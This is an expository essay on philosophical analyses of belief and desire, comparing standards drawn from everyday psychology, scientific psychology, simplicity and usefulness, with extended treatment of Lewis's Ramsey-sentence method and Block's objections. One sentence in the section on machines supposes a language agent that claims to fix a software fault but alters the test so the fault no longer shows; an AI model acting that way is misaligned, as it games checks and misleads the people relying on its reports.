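# How to judge philosophical analyses of belief and desire: everyday psychology, scientific psychology and simplicity

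## What an analysis of belief and desire is, and what it can be judged by

An analysis of belief is a general statement of what it takes for a person or anything else to believe something. An analysis of desire does the same for wanting. Philosophers have proposed many analyses of both, all of which start from explanations that anyone can give. For example, a neighbour who sees a woman leave the house with an umbrella can explain that she took it because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry.

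Belief, as philosophers use the word, is the attitude a person has in taking something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) adds that this requires no reflection and implies no doubt. People believe that they have heads, for example, but hardly ever think about it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), an encyclopedia article for cognitive scientists, gives nearly the same definition. The disagreement is over what having that attitude consists in. Every belief or desire also has a content, which is what the person believes or wants, and a clause beginning with "that" usually states it. The umbrella carrier believes that it will rain, and a farmer may hope for the same thing. When the content turns out false, a belief is mistaken, but a desire is only unsatisfied. If the day stays fine, the woman's belief was mistaken. If she gets soaked despite her umbrella,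 she still made no mistake in wanting to stay dry.

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by citing states such as belief and desire. It can explain even odd behaviour. Hartner (2016), in *Folk Psychology Revisited*, takes an example from a novel, in which Bill Bob tears the pages out of his pocket bible because he believes it is a chequebook and he wants to buy candy. Hartner also complains that philosophers often define folk psychology as a tacit theory that ordinary people carry in their heads. That is a disputed hypothesis about how people explain and predict behaviour, so it is safer to use the term only for the practice.

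### The main kinds of analysis

Behaviourists tried to define mental states by what people do or are disposed to do. As a first attempt, Rudolf Carnap proposed that John believes that snow is white if he is disposed to respond affirmatively to "Snow is white" or to a logically equivalent sentence. Stephen Stich (1983), in *The Theory-Theory*, a chapter of his book on folk psychology, calls such definitions plain false. John may believe that snow is white but deny it because he wants to deceive his questioner or fears that an honest answer will get him hit. One can add that John understands English, is paying attention and wants to let others know what he thinks, but each addition brings back a mental term of the kind behaviourists set out to define. Similarly, someone who believes that rain is coming will take an umbrella only if she also believes that it keeps the water off and she doesn't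 enjoy getting wet.

Dispositionalists still analyze belief in terms of dispositions, but most recent versions include mental dispositions as well as behavioral ones. On these versions, to believe that it will rain is to be disposed, other things being equal, to take an umbrella, to feel surprised at a blue sky and to conclude that the picnic is off. A Muscovite in 1937 who kept quiet for his own safety could still count as believing that Stalin's purges were wrong, because of what he felt and what he told himself in private.

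Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. Dark clouds typically cause the belief that it will rain, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, typically causes an intention to take an umbrella. What the state is made of does not matter, so a Martian with silicon-based states could have mental states too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) points out. Commonsense functionalists take the roles from everyday psychology, and psychofunctionalists take them from scientific psychology.

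Representationalists hold that a person believes that it will rain if her mind contains a representation with that content and she draws on it in the right way when she reasons and plans. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought"; others think they are more like maps. Most philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of the representationalist view.

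Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that an observer would assign to it in the best interpretation of its behaviour. Donald Davidson imagined meeting a being with a wholly unfamiliar language and trying to understand what it says by watching it in its surroundings. For him, a believer is a being that could in principle be understood in this way.

These labels overlap. Fodor was a functionalist as well as a representationalist, and Daniel Dennett, the other famous interpretationist, has functionalist leanings too. Still, there is a real division between the views, which an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves just as a human being would, but nobody knows what is in his head. Dispositionalists and interpretationists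 can say, from what they have already seen, that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A strict representationalist has to reserve judgement until someone finds the right structure inside him.

An analysis is reductive if it states the conditions for belief without using any mental terms. Behaviourists tried and failed to give a reductive analysis, and the newer dispositionalists gave up that aim. Functionalists claim to have one, using a technique from Frank Ramsey and David Lewis that defines a whole family of mental states at once by their links to stimulation, to behaviour and to one another. Much of the demand for reduction came from physicalists, who hold that everything, including the mind, is physical. A reductive analysis would help to show how a purely physical thing can have beliefs. An analysis that explains belief through other mental phenomena, such as surprise and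 inner speech, is compatible with physicalism but does little to advance it.

Stich is not persuaded by the demand. In *A Content Theory of Belief* (1983), another chapter of the same book, he remarks that two and a half thousand years of attempts at reductive definition have arguably produced no interesting successes. Anthropologists, by contrast, describe unfamiliar concepts very well by tracing how they connect with one another and with the rituals and practices of the people who use them. If he is right, an analysis of belief can mention desire and an analysis of desire can mention belief, and both can still be informative.

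### Three projects that look alike

A philosopher who writes "belief is such-and-such" may be describing the ordinary concept of belief. The evidence for such a description is how competent speakers use the word, and a good description captures their usage even where it is muddled. This is Stich's project, and he contrasts it with "protoscience", which tries to find out what the states that people call beliefs actually are. Protoscientists can use any evidence, including laboratory results that no ordinary speaker has heard of. Similarly, a chemist who reports that water is H2O is describing the substance, not what Shakespeare meant by the word. Stich chose not to start with protoscience because protoscientists assume that the word "belief" names something, and he thought that an open question. The concepts of folk psychology might be true of nothing, as those of folk medicine and folk cosmology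 often turned out to be.

Other philosophers propose a better concept. Carnap called this "explication", which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose. Eric Schwitzgebel (2017) takes a similar approach in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*. He argues that the facts sometimes leave open more than one way to classify a case, and that people can then choose between them in light of their interests and values. He thinks this choice has limits, since no reasonable scheme classifies a coffee mug as a person.

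Authors mix these projects up, occasionally in a single list. Carl Hempel analysed the statement "Paul has a toothache" with a list that begins with Paul's weeping and his saying that he has a toothache, and goes on to a decayed tooth with exposed pulp, changes in blood pressure and processes in the central nervous system. The later items are a sensible start on the science of toothache, but they fail as an account of what ordinary speakers mean, since people who know nothing of nervous systems know what a toothache is. Stich observes that Hempel doesn't indicate that he has gone beyond ordinary vocabulary.

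The same confusion can make two authors seem to contradict each other when they don't. Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, distinguishes the attitude that people ascribe to each other, and to their cats, from the cognitive state that some scientists posit. On his account, having the attitude means living in a certain pattern, with dispositions to act, react, think and feel in ways that an actual observer identifies with taking the world to be some way. Curry could therefore accept a psychologist's claim that beliefs are stored representations, as a claim about the cognitive state, without changing his account of the attitude.

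Other disputes are harder to explain away. Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, claims that his view can handle cases in which a person is in between believing and not believing, and that representationalism cannot. Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that his improvements to dispositionalism do not succeed. They and Schwitzgebel are talking about the same cases and want the same thing from a theory of them, so one side is wrong.

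### Four standards

The most familiar way to test an analysis is to compare it with everyday psychology. By this standard, a good analysis counts as believers those whom competent users of the word would count, and it preserves explanations like the one about the umbrella. Stich's objection to Carnap relies on this standard. John lies about snow, but everyone would still say he believes it is white, so Carnap's definition must be rejected. The standard matters because an analysis that strays too far from ordinary use may be a good account of something other than belief or desire.

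Philosophers who judge an analysis by scientific psychology ask whether it picks out states that researchers need to explain how people learn, remember and decide. They give little weight to everyday verdicts on hard cases, much as zoologists give little weight to popular opinion on whether whales are fish. One risk is that the mature science may have no use for anything much like belief. Philosophers who have relied on it alone may then have to conclude, with the eliminativists, that nobody believes anything.

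Simplicity also matters. If two analyses cover the cases about equally well, the one with fewer conditions and exceptions seems better. Readers are right to be suspicious when a behaviourist keeps adding conditions, such as that the silent Muscovite would speak up if the political climate changed, or that a paralysed woman would fetch the umbrella if she recovered. But some untidiness is normal even in physics, where respectable laws often hold only when other things are equal. It is also unclear what counts as simplicity, since an analysis may be short to state yet require many inner states, or the reverse.

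Finally, an analysis can be judged by its usefulness. People use the concept of belief to predict one another, hold one another responsible and examine themselves, and scientists use it to design experiments. A philosopher who judges by usefulness picks the analysis that best serves the purpose at hand, and has to accept that another purpose may require a different analysis.

The four standards agree about the umbrella case: on any reasonable analysis, the woman had the belief about rain. They can disagree about whether a person believes a claim that he sincerely asserts but does not consistently act on. Schwitzgebel describes a graduate student, Daniel, who says with passion and sincerity that low-wage workers deserve at least as much respect as well-paid professionals. He votes accordingly and argues about it with his uncle. But he defers without thinking to doctors and lawyers, listens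 less closely to people who look poor, and comes across as condescending when he tries to be respectful to a man bussing tables.

Everyday psychology seems to support both answers. People normally take a sincere speaker at his word, and Saul Kripke turned that habit into the principle that a normal speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence believes it. But people also say that someone like Daniel doesn't really believe what he says. A scientific psychologist would want to know what produces the two kinds of behaviour. Tamar Gendler proposes that people like Daniel do believe what they endorse, and that their contrary reactions come from a more automatic, associative state, which she calls "alief". Whether such a state exists is an empirical question, and neither Daniel nor his uncle is an authority on it.

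A philosopher who values simplicity will be drawn to an unqualified rule, either that people believe what they sincerely endorse or that they believe what they act on. Daniel counts as a believer only under the first rule. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, holds that such conflicts force a choice, because only one of belief's connections, with speech or with action, can be part of what belief is.

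Schwitzgebel thinks Daniel is in between believing and not believing, much as a person can be brave in some ways and cowardly in others. His grounds are practical and moral. If sincere endorsement were enough for belief, Daniel could be satisfied with his views and stop there, but if belief also requires living accordingly, he has reason to look at how he treats people. This is a good argument if the purpose is to encourage that kind of self-examination, but a pollster who wants to know how Daniel will vote would do better to count him as a believer. Schwitzgebel had earlier reached the same verdict for a different reason. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) treated such people as in between because their momentary judgements diverge from their standing dispositions, and he later described that earlier argument as mainly theoretical. So two philosophers could agree about Daniel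 and still disagree about what makes an analysis good.

### The intentional stance, and machines

Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) introduced it with the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's next move from physics, by following the electrical energy through its circuits. This is the physical stance, and for chess it is hopeless in practice. The opponent could also take the design stance, which means learning the program, assuming that nothing is broken, and following the instructions through. The best programs of 1971 were already too complex for that, even for the people who wrote them. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the computer has information about the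 board and the goal of winning, and works out the most rational move.

Dennett (1981) gives a general recipe in *True Believers* for predicting what a thing will do. First, we decide to treat it as a rational agent. Next, we work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want, on the same basis. Finally, we predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes.

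So far this is only a method of prediction, and one can use it without holding any view about what belief is. In 1971 Dennett said that his definition did not imply that the computer really has beliefs, and that the predictions are the same whether one calls its states "beliefs" or "belief-analogues". By 1981 he had turned the method into an analysis, holding that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He saw that this might count too many things as believers. One can "predict" that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern on the ground that everybody already knew what it would do, so the strategy adds no predictive power.

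Whether a machine has a belief can depend on the standard we choose. Suppose a chess program contains many specific strategies and, as a result, almost always tries to get its queen out early, but no representation in it has the content "get the queen out early". People who agree on every move the program makes and every line of its code can still disagree about whether it believes that it should get its queen out early. An interpretationist can say that it does, if ascribing the belief is part of the simplest accurate way to predict its play. A representationalist who requires a stored content will say that it doesn't. Most philosophers, judging by the ordinary meaning of "believe", would not say that the program literally believes this. How useful the ascription is also depends on who uses it. It helps an opponent anticipate the queen's early move, but a programmer who wants to remove the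 habit needs to know which strategies produce it.

The same problem arises for language models, which are AI systems trained to continue text, and for language agents, which are language models with memory and tools for longer tasks. Suppose an agent writes that its goal is to fix a fault in some software, but then changes the test so that the fault no longer shows. As with Daniel, its statement and its conduct suggest different goals, and researchers who examine its internal workings may find something that matches neither. To say what the agent wanted, we first have to decide whether each of these counts as evidence of wanting, and how much.

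## The view that an analysis should fit everyday psychology

Commonsense functionalists judge an analysis of belief by how well it matches what ordinary people already think beliefs do. The philosopher David Lewis gave the view its standard form between the 1970s and the 1990s, and Frank Jackson defended the method behind it.

### The charge of changing the subject

The best argument for judging an analysis by everyday psychology is that we need to know what we mean by "belief" before we can tell whether somebody has discovered what beliefs are or has discovered something else. Suppose a research group announces that beliefs are a rhythm in the brainstem, which speeds up after meals and has no effect on what people notice, say or do. If the group's recordings are flawless, a critic has to object that this rhythm isn't what anyone means by "belief", because a belief about rain should have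 something to do with seeing clouds and carrying umbrellas.

Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), compares philosophers to bounty hunters, who won't get far in looking for a man unless they attend to how the poster describes him. He wants only a modest role for this kind of analysis. It helps people who already have the facts in one vocabulary, such as physics, to work out what is true in another, such as the vocabulary of belief and desire, but it doesn't settle what the world is like.

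In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) turns the argument against an imaginary opponent called Strawman, who believes in a language of thought. Strawman may be tempted to give up on the ordinary concept of belief and present his view as cognitive science. Lewis replies that the view could then no longer explain the well-known facts about belief, because "belief" is the everyday name for a state that everyday psychology posits. Strawman also could no longer test his theory with thought experiments, since these only bring out what people already think.

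Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, answer that Lewis begs the question. Strawman accepts a causal theory of reference, on which "belief" works much as "water" does. The word refers to whatever has the right causal relation to people's use of it, even if they are wrong about what that is. On this theory, thought experiments provide some evidence about belief, but laboratory results can overrule that evidence. This weakens Lewis's argument, but much of it still holds. Many things are causally connected with our use of the word "belief", and it is hard to see how anyone could pick out the right one without some ordinary assumptions about what beliefs do. Those assumptions might be few, though, and wrong in many details.

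### From platitudes to definitions

Lewis's method for turning everyday psychology into definitions builds on an idea of Frank Ramsey's. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces it with a detective who explains a murder to the guests at a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but by the end they understand them, because each name stands for whoever did what the detective says its bearer did. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all this, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

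Lewis proposes that "belief" and "desire" get their meaning in the same way, from a large body of platitudes about the mind that everybody knows. Three invented ones about the umbrella will do for an illustration:

1. Dark clouds in front of a person's open eyes typically cause the belief that it will rain.
2. Putting on a good suit typically causes the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry together typically cause a person to take an umbrella.

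We can join the three with "and" and call the result T(belief, desire). We want to define the two mental terms. Lewis calls all the other words, such as "clouds" and "cause", O-terms, for "old" or "original", because people understood them before they heard the theory.

Next, replace the mental terms with variables. This gives T(x, y), an incomplete statement: dark clouds typically cause x, good suits typically cause y, and x and y together typically cause umbrella-taking. Adding "there are" at the front turns it into the Ramsey sentence:

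∃x ∃y T(x, y)

In words, there are two states related in these ways to clouds, suits, umbrellas and each other. The Ramsey sentence contains no mental terms, but it implies everything the original theory implied about clouds, suits and umbrellas.

A person who uses a name normally takes it that there is exactly one thing with that name. Lewis therefore adds that only one pair of states fits, and reads off the definition:

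(belief, desire) = the one pair (x, y) such that T(x, y)

The belief that it will rain is the first member of that pair, and the desire to stay dry is the second.

Suppose neuroscientists find that dark clouds typically cause a brain state N1, that good suits typically cause a brain state N2, and that the two states together typically cause people to go out with umbrellas. If no other pair of states does the same, N1 is the belief and N2 is the desire. Lewis insists that this identification follows deductively from the meanings of the words and the neuroscience, which leaves nobody a choice to make. Other philosophers who identified mental states with brain states had usually described the identification as a choice that scientists would make because it simplified their overall theory.

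The method also deals with a problem the behaviourists couldn't solve, which was that their definitions of mental terms kept relying on other mental terms. Lewis's definition of the belief about rain avoids the word "desire" by describing the partner state only as "some state y that good suits typically cause and that combines with x in such-and-such a way". He defines both terms at once, as a "package deal", so neither definition relies on the other.

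Descriptions of behaviour can still bring in mental vocabulary. Saying that somebody took an umbrella may imply that she meant to. Lewis discusses a similar case, in which a player kicks a ball to a team-mate. One could describe the kick by the speed of the foot, but ordinary people know nothing about that. He suggests describing it as a movement that would send a ball to a team-mate if the player were on flat ground with a ball in front of him and a team-mate some distance away. A mindless mechanical toy could move that way, so the description implies nothing about the player's mind.

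Three platitudes are too few to single out one pair of states. Dark clouds also cause a state early in the visual system, and that state helps cause people to take umbrellas, so more than one pair would satisfy T. In 1972 Lewis would have said that "belief" in that case names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. By 1994 he was more inclined to say that the word's reference was indeterminate. More platitudes would rule out some of these pairs. For example, the belief about rain can also come from a radio forecast, and it makes people call off picnics.

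Nobody could write out separate platitudes for every belief a person might have. Lewis avoids needing them by treating belief as one relation between people and propositions, much as temperature is one relation between objects and numbers. A single platitude can then cover all the cases: people tend to do what they believe will bring about what they want.

### Why near enough is good enough

Lewis's detective might say that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37. Strictly, the story is then true of nobody, but the guests would conclude that the detective had got one detail wrong, not that Y didn't exist. So Lewis lets the names refer to whatever fits the story best, provided that it fits well enough and nothing else fits equally well.

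He applies this to the mind by requiring only that most of the platitudes hold. For the three platitudes about the umbrella, the theory becomes "1 and 2, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3". If good suits turn out to make no difference to N2, the second platitude is false, but N1 and N2 still satisfy the other two, so people would still have beliefs and desires.

It is vague how closely states must fit the roles to count as beliefs and desires. Lewis's example is "dephlogisticated air", a name from a discarded chemical theory for the gas we call oxygen. He thinks it is indeterminate whether that name referred to oxygen or to nothing. He is confident that everyday psychology is far more accurate than that theory was, but he accepts that if no states came anywhere near playing the roles, there would be no beliefs or desires. For Lewis it is true by definition that either most of the platitudes about mental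 states are true or there are no such states.

### What the standard demands, and what it leaves open

An analysis fails by this standard if it conflicts with clear ordinary verdicts, as Carnap's did in the case where John lied about the snow. Lewis's analysis passes because it concerns only what a state typically does. It therefore allows for a resolute deceiver who always behaves as if his mental states were different, and for a totally paralysed person who has a rich mental life but no behaviour.

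An analysis can also fail by requiring too much, as Hempel's did by including the nervous system in the meaning of "toothache". Lewis says the meaning of "belief" allows that the state that plays the role might even be a state of an enormous assemblage of beer cans. We can rule this out in our own case because of what we know about human bodies.

Where ordinary people have no settled verdict, a faithful analysis shouldn't invent one. *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott's defence of Lewis, draws on Lewis's letters and papers to show how often he made this point. We use everyday psychology to deal with one another, so there is little reason for it to contain answers to rare or fanciful cases. Lewis adds that there may be a definite fact even when the question is vague. For example, it may be neither true nor false that you love someone, even though you are definitely in an equivocal state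 of mind that is hard to describe. He could say the same about Daniel, the graduate student whose conduct doesn't match his egalitarian speeches, but then the analysis wouldn't decide whether Daniel believes in equality.

Lewis also leaves it to scientists to discover how a mind stores what it believes. He compares two pieces of paper that each contain the information that the Melbourne suburb of Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. One is covered with sentences, and the other is a map. It may be possible to cut out a snippet of the first that carries only this information, but any piece of the map that shows Collingwood to the east of Fitzroy will also show something else, such as the street along their border. A person has many separate beliefs if thought is like the sentences, but one large system if it is like the map, in which case "beliefs" is plural only in the way that "the blues" is.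 Lewis holds that ordinary people have no view on this, so an analysis of their concept shouldn't include one. He therefore rejects representationalism as an account of what "belief" means, though he allows that it might be true of our brains.

Margolis and Laurence agree that everyday psychology doesn't commit us to sentences in the head, but they doubt that maps are a serious alternative. A sentence can express only that San Francisco is north of Los Angeles. If people generally understand a sentence by having a thought with the same content, some thoughts must have only that content too, and a map can't provide it. They also ask what feature of a map could correspond to the belief that the sugar would dissolve if you put it in the coffee.

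Lewis can answer the point about single contents by saying that a person who believes San Francisco is north of Los Angeles has a whole system of belief according to which, among other things, it is. The sugar example is harder for him, because he says little about what a map-like mind would be like and nothing about how it would represent what would happen if things were different. But his claim about the concept of belief doesn't depend on whether maps could represent this. Even if only sentences could, that would be a discovery about minds and not part of what "belief" means.

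### The madman and the Martian

The word "typically" in the platitudes raises the question of in whom a state's causes and effects have to be typical. Lewis took this up in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), where he describes two imaginary people. The madman feels pain, but his pain has odd causes, makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and gives him no inclination to make it stop. The Martian's pain has the ordinary causes and effects, but his body is quite unlike ours, and the inflation of cavities in his feet plays the role of pain. Lewis thought that both are possible. But the Martian can't be in pain if pain is a particular human brain state, and the madman can't be in pain if that requires being in a state that plays the pain role in oneself.

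Lewis's solution is that a state is pain for a population if it plays the pain role in nearly all of its members. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the population appropriate to him. The madman is in pain because he is in the brain state that plays this role in human beings generally. The Martian is in pain because the state of his feet plays this role in Martians generally.

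In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis extends this to belief and desire by comparison with a pocket calculator. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that type. Lewis says that a defective unit in that state also has the number in its register, even though the state does something else in that unit. Similarly, a man might believe himself a fool although nothing in his conduct suggests it, because he is in the state that is that belief in other people. Elliott argues that this reliance on the population follows directly from Lewis's analysis, because ordinary people allow that a few individuals may have mental states that rarely do what such states normally do.

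The case seems weaker for belief than for pain. We can imagine that the madman's state hurts, whatever it makes him do. But suppose that N1, which in everyone else is the belief that it will rain, occurs at random in one man and doesn't affect what he says, does or expects. It is not at all obvious that he believes it will rain, and a dispositionalist would say he doesn't.

A further objection applies to both. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (Schwitzgebel 2011) describes a madman whose state plays the role of hunger in him but the role of pain in most people. On Lewis's view he is in pain, and he could apparently stop it by killing everyone who is normal, since his state would then be hunger in the whole surviving population. One of Schwitzgebel's readers proposed counting the dead as part of the population. Schwitzgebel replied that a person's pain would then depend on past events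 that may have left no trace in his body. In his postscripts, Lewis had already counted some people who might have existed, which makes the genocide objection much weaker. But a person's mental state still depends on others, as Lewis admitted. He saw no way to fully accept both that a mental state can fail to play its role and that a person's mental states depend only on him, and he called his view a compromise.

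It is also hard to say which population is the appropriate one. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets out Lewis's four criteria and applies them to a mad Martian, whose foot cavities inflate but don't play the pain role in him. Lewis wanted to say that he is in pain because he belongs with the other Martians. If the criteria count equally, three populations tie:

| Population | Made up of human beings | Includes him | He is normal in it | A natural kind |
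|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings | yes | no | no | yes |
| Martians | no | yes | no | yes |
| Mad Martians | no | yes | yes | no |

Giving less weight to being human and to being normal breaks the tie, but different cases then require different rankings of those two criteria. Suppose that human beings belong to a larger natural kind, most of whose members are wired like the human madman. To keep comparing him with human beings, Lewis has to give being human more weight than being normal. But to compare an intelligent robot with robots of the same design, which are not a natural kind, he has to give being normal more weight. Alward concludes that the view may be impossible to repair. Lewis, however, never promised that the criteria would settle every hard case, and he was willing to say that where they conflict, it is indeterminate what the individual believes or wants. Such indeterminacy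 is tolerable for mad Martians but less so for robots, because the question of what to compare a machine with comes up whenever somebody builds a new kind.

### Can anyone list the platitudes?

In 1972 Lewis told his readers to collect all the platitudes they could think of. Nobody has produced anything close to a complete list, and critics can fairly ask what a definition is worth if no one can write it down. Many of the obvious platitudes are also too crude. For example, people who want to stay dry and believe it will rain often leave their umbrella behind because they have a car.

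Lewis later answered that the principles are mostly tacit, like the rules of grammar. English speakers follow rules they can't state, but notice when somebody breaks one. By 1994 he offered only "a recipe for analyses", to apply once someone had elicited the principles. The principles needn't be stated in everyday language. Elliott quotes a 1973 letter in which Lewis says it would be enough if an ordinary person, once a principle was explained to him, could recognise it as something he had believed all along. Lewis thought that a systematic statement of the principles would look much like the mathematical theory of rational choice, with allowances for human error.

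The comparison with grammar makes the objection less serious. But linguists have to gather evidence about what speakers accept, and they often disagree about which rules explain it. If everyday psychology is similar, a philosopher relying on reflection alone has no special authority about what it contains. Jackson accepted this, and said he supported opinion polls where they were necessary.

### Is everyday psychology a theory?

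Lewis treats everyday psychology as if it were a scientific theory that introduced the words "belief" and "desire", though he doesn't think this ever happened. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had told a story about ancestors who spoke only of outward things until a genius proposed inner states to explain how people behave. Lewis calls the story a myth, but possibly a good one, in the sense that our words may mean what they would if it were true. He says that one could test this like any other hypothesis about meaning, but that he hasn't. His one piece of evidence is that the hypothesis would explain why the platitudes seem true by definition and why so many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible. This is thin support, since it rests largely on what philosophers find plausible.

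Simulation theorists, among them Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, deny that people need a theory to predict one another. The neighbour can imagine wearing the woman's suit and looking at those clouds, and see what he would decide to do. He uses his own mind as a model of hers, so he needs few general principles about minds, if any. A commonsense functionalist can accept this, because Lewis's claim is about what words such as "belief" mean, not how people make predictions. Someone who predicts by simulation may still agree, when asked, that beliefs about rain typically come from clouds and forecasts. But if simulation theory is right, Lewis can't use people's ability to predict one another to show that they must know such principles.

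Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Folk Psychology as a Model* (2005), suggests that what people share is skill with a model. Physicists can all use the model of a frictionless plane while disagreeing about how closely a given slope resembles it. Similarly, people may all be good at working out what an agent with certain beliefs and desires would do, yet disagree about how the model relates to what is in people's heads. Some may think that separate inner states match the parts of the model, while others use it only to predict behaviour. This is a more serious problem for Lewis than simulation is. His Ramsey sentence makes a definite claim about inner causes, and if people don't share that claim, it can't be the meaning their words share. Lewis could reply that his definitions already allow for imperfect fit, and that users of the model are looking for a good fit. He would still have to say in which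 respects the fit must be good, and on Godfrey-Smith's account ordinary people may not agree about that.

Victoria McGeer, in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007), and Tadeusz Zawidzki, in *Mindshaping* (2013), hold that people use talk of beliefs and desires to shape one another as well as to describe one another. A woman who says it is going to pour and then leaves without her umbrella can expect to be asked why. Children hear such questions constantly and learn to act in ways that fit what they say, which makes them easier to predict.

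If this is right, it helps explain why the platitudes are true, and Lewis could welcome it. But it also suggests that some of them are rules. "People who expect rain and want to stay dry take umbrellas" may partly state what such people ought to do, as "bishops move diagonally" states a rule of chess. Lewis's definitions mention only what states typically cause. A defender of his method would have to show either that the causal platitudes are enough to fix the meaning of "belief", or that the definitions can include the rules.

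## The view that an analysis should fit scientific psychology

Psychofunctionalists agree with Lewis that belief and desire are states with certain typical causes and effects, but they want scientists to find out what those causes and effects are. Ned Block introduced the name in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) for the position of Jerry Fodor, Hilary Putnam and Gilbert Harman. Lewis thinks a definition of belief states what the word means, much as "unmarried man" states what "bachelor" means, whereas psychofunctionalists think it is a scientific hypothesis that experiments can show to be false.

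### The comparison with water

For thousands of years people recognised water by its look, its taste and where they found it. Then chemists discovered that it is H2O. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. Many philosophers agree with him that XYZ isn't water, even though nobody in 1700 could have told the two liquids apart. The everyday description of water helped people find the substance, but it doesn't determine what counts as water.

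Psychofunctionalists agree with Lewis's opponent Strawman, as Margolis and Laurence defend him, that "belief" works in the same way. They think that if psychologists find some of the platitudes about belief to be wrong, we should give up those platitudes.

The comparison also gives psychofunctionalists an answer to the charge of changing the subject. The chemists were still talking about water, because they began with samples that everybody called water. Psychologists can likewise begin with clear cases of belief and look for what they have in common. A brainstem rhythm that speeds up after meals would still not count as belief, since it has no connection with any of the clear cases.

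Unlike the chemists who found out what water is made of, psychofunctionalists look only for what beliefs do. They may also find that the word "belief" doesn't pick out a single kind of state. Nearly all the samples that people called water had the same structure, but "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. If the states that people call beliefs have nothing important in common, psychofunctionalists will have to divide them into several kinds or conclude, with the eliminativists, that there are no beliefs.

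One reason to expect better luck is that scientists already find the category useful. Mandelbaum and Ballarini, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describe experiments in which researchers give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it. They then tell half of each group that the cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they don't. By comparing the four groups, researchers can separate the effects of nicotine from the effects of believing one is getting it. Gu and colleagues found in 2015 that the belief affected cravings more than the nicotine did.

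Fodor was optimistic because everyday psychology works well. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he pointed out that if a stranger tells you on the telephone that he will arrive on a certain flight, he will usually be there when you go to the airport. Fodor thought that a practice this reliable must be roughly right about what goes on in people's heads, so a mature psychology would keep beliefs and desires and add detail.

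### The same method with a different theory

Block shows that commonsense functionalists and psychofunctionalists can use the same method of definition, the one that Lewis took from Ramsey. His example is a tiny theory of pain: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing "pain" and "worry" with variables gives this definition:

x is in pain if and only if there are two states, F1 and F2, such that skin damage causes F1, F1 causes F2 and a cry of "Ouch", F2 causes a wrinkled brow, and x is in F1.

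For a theory of any size, the definition has the form:

x is in pain ↔ ∃F1 … ∃Fn [T(F1 … Fn; I1 … Ik; O1 … Om) & x has F1]

Here T is the whole psychological theory, the I's are inputs such as skin damage, and the O's are outputs such as the cry. Block's formula defines pain as being in some state that plays the role, while Lewis identifies pain with the particular state that plays it. This small difference doesn't matter for the choice between everyday and scientific psychology. A commonsense functionalist takes T to be what everybody knows about the mind, and a psychofunctionalist takes T to be the best scientific theory.

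Commonsense functionalists can describe inputs and outputs only in terms of things ordinary people could know about, such as objects near the person and movements of the body, while psychofunctionalists can also mention signals in the sensory and motor nerves. This gives psychofunctionalists many more inputs and outputs to use in their definitions, but it also makes those definitions more likely to exclude creatures with different nerves, or with none.

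### Too many minds or too few

Block calls a theory liberal if it attributes mental states to things that don't have them. The tiny theory of pain is very liberal. Somebody could build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "Ouch" and two internal states connected in the right way, and it would satisfy the theory's definition of pain without feeling anything. A commonsense functionalist will answer that a real theory would contain far more than the tiny one.

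Block describes a system that satisfies a theory of any size. In his example, the government of China persuades a billion citizens to run a human mind for an hour. Each citizen has a radio and one simple task. One citizen, for instance, sends out a certain signal and changes the letter G to an M when satellites display the G and a certain signal comes in. Together the citizens control an artificial body, and their system passes from state to state exactly as you would. According to functionalists, the system should have a mind like yours, which Block finds absurd.

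Block argues that slowness would not prevent such a system from having a mind, since we could meet intelligent creatures who live so slowly that we would need time-lapse photography to talk to them. To exclude swarms of bees, Putnam had proposed that nothing feels pain if its parts could feel pain by themselves. Against this, Block imagines matter made of tiny people flying spaceships that behave just like our electrons and protons. If you ate food made of this matter for some years, your body would come to consist mostly of it. But your nerves would work as before, and you would surely still be able to think and feel pain.

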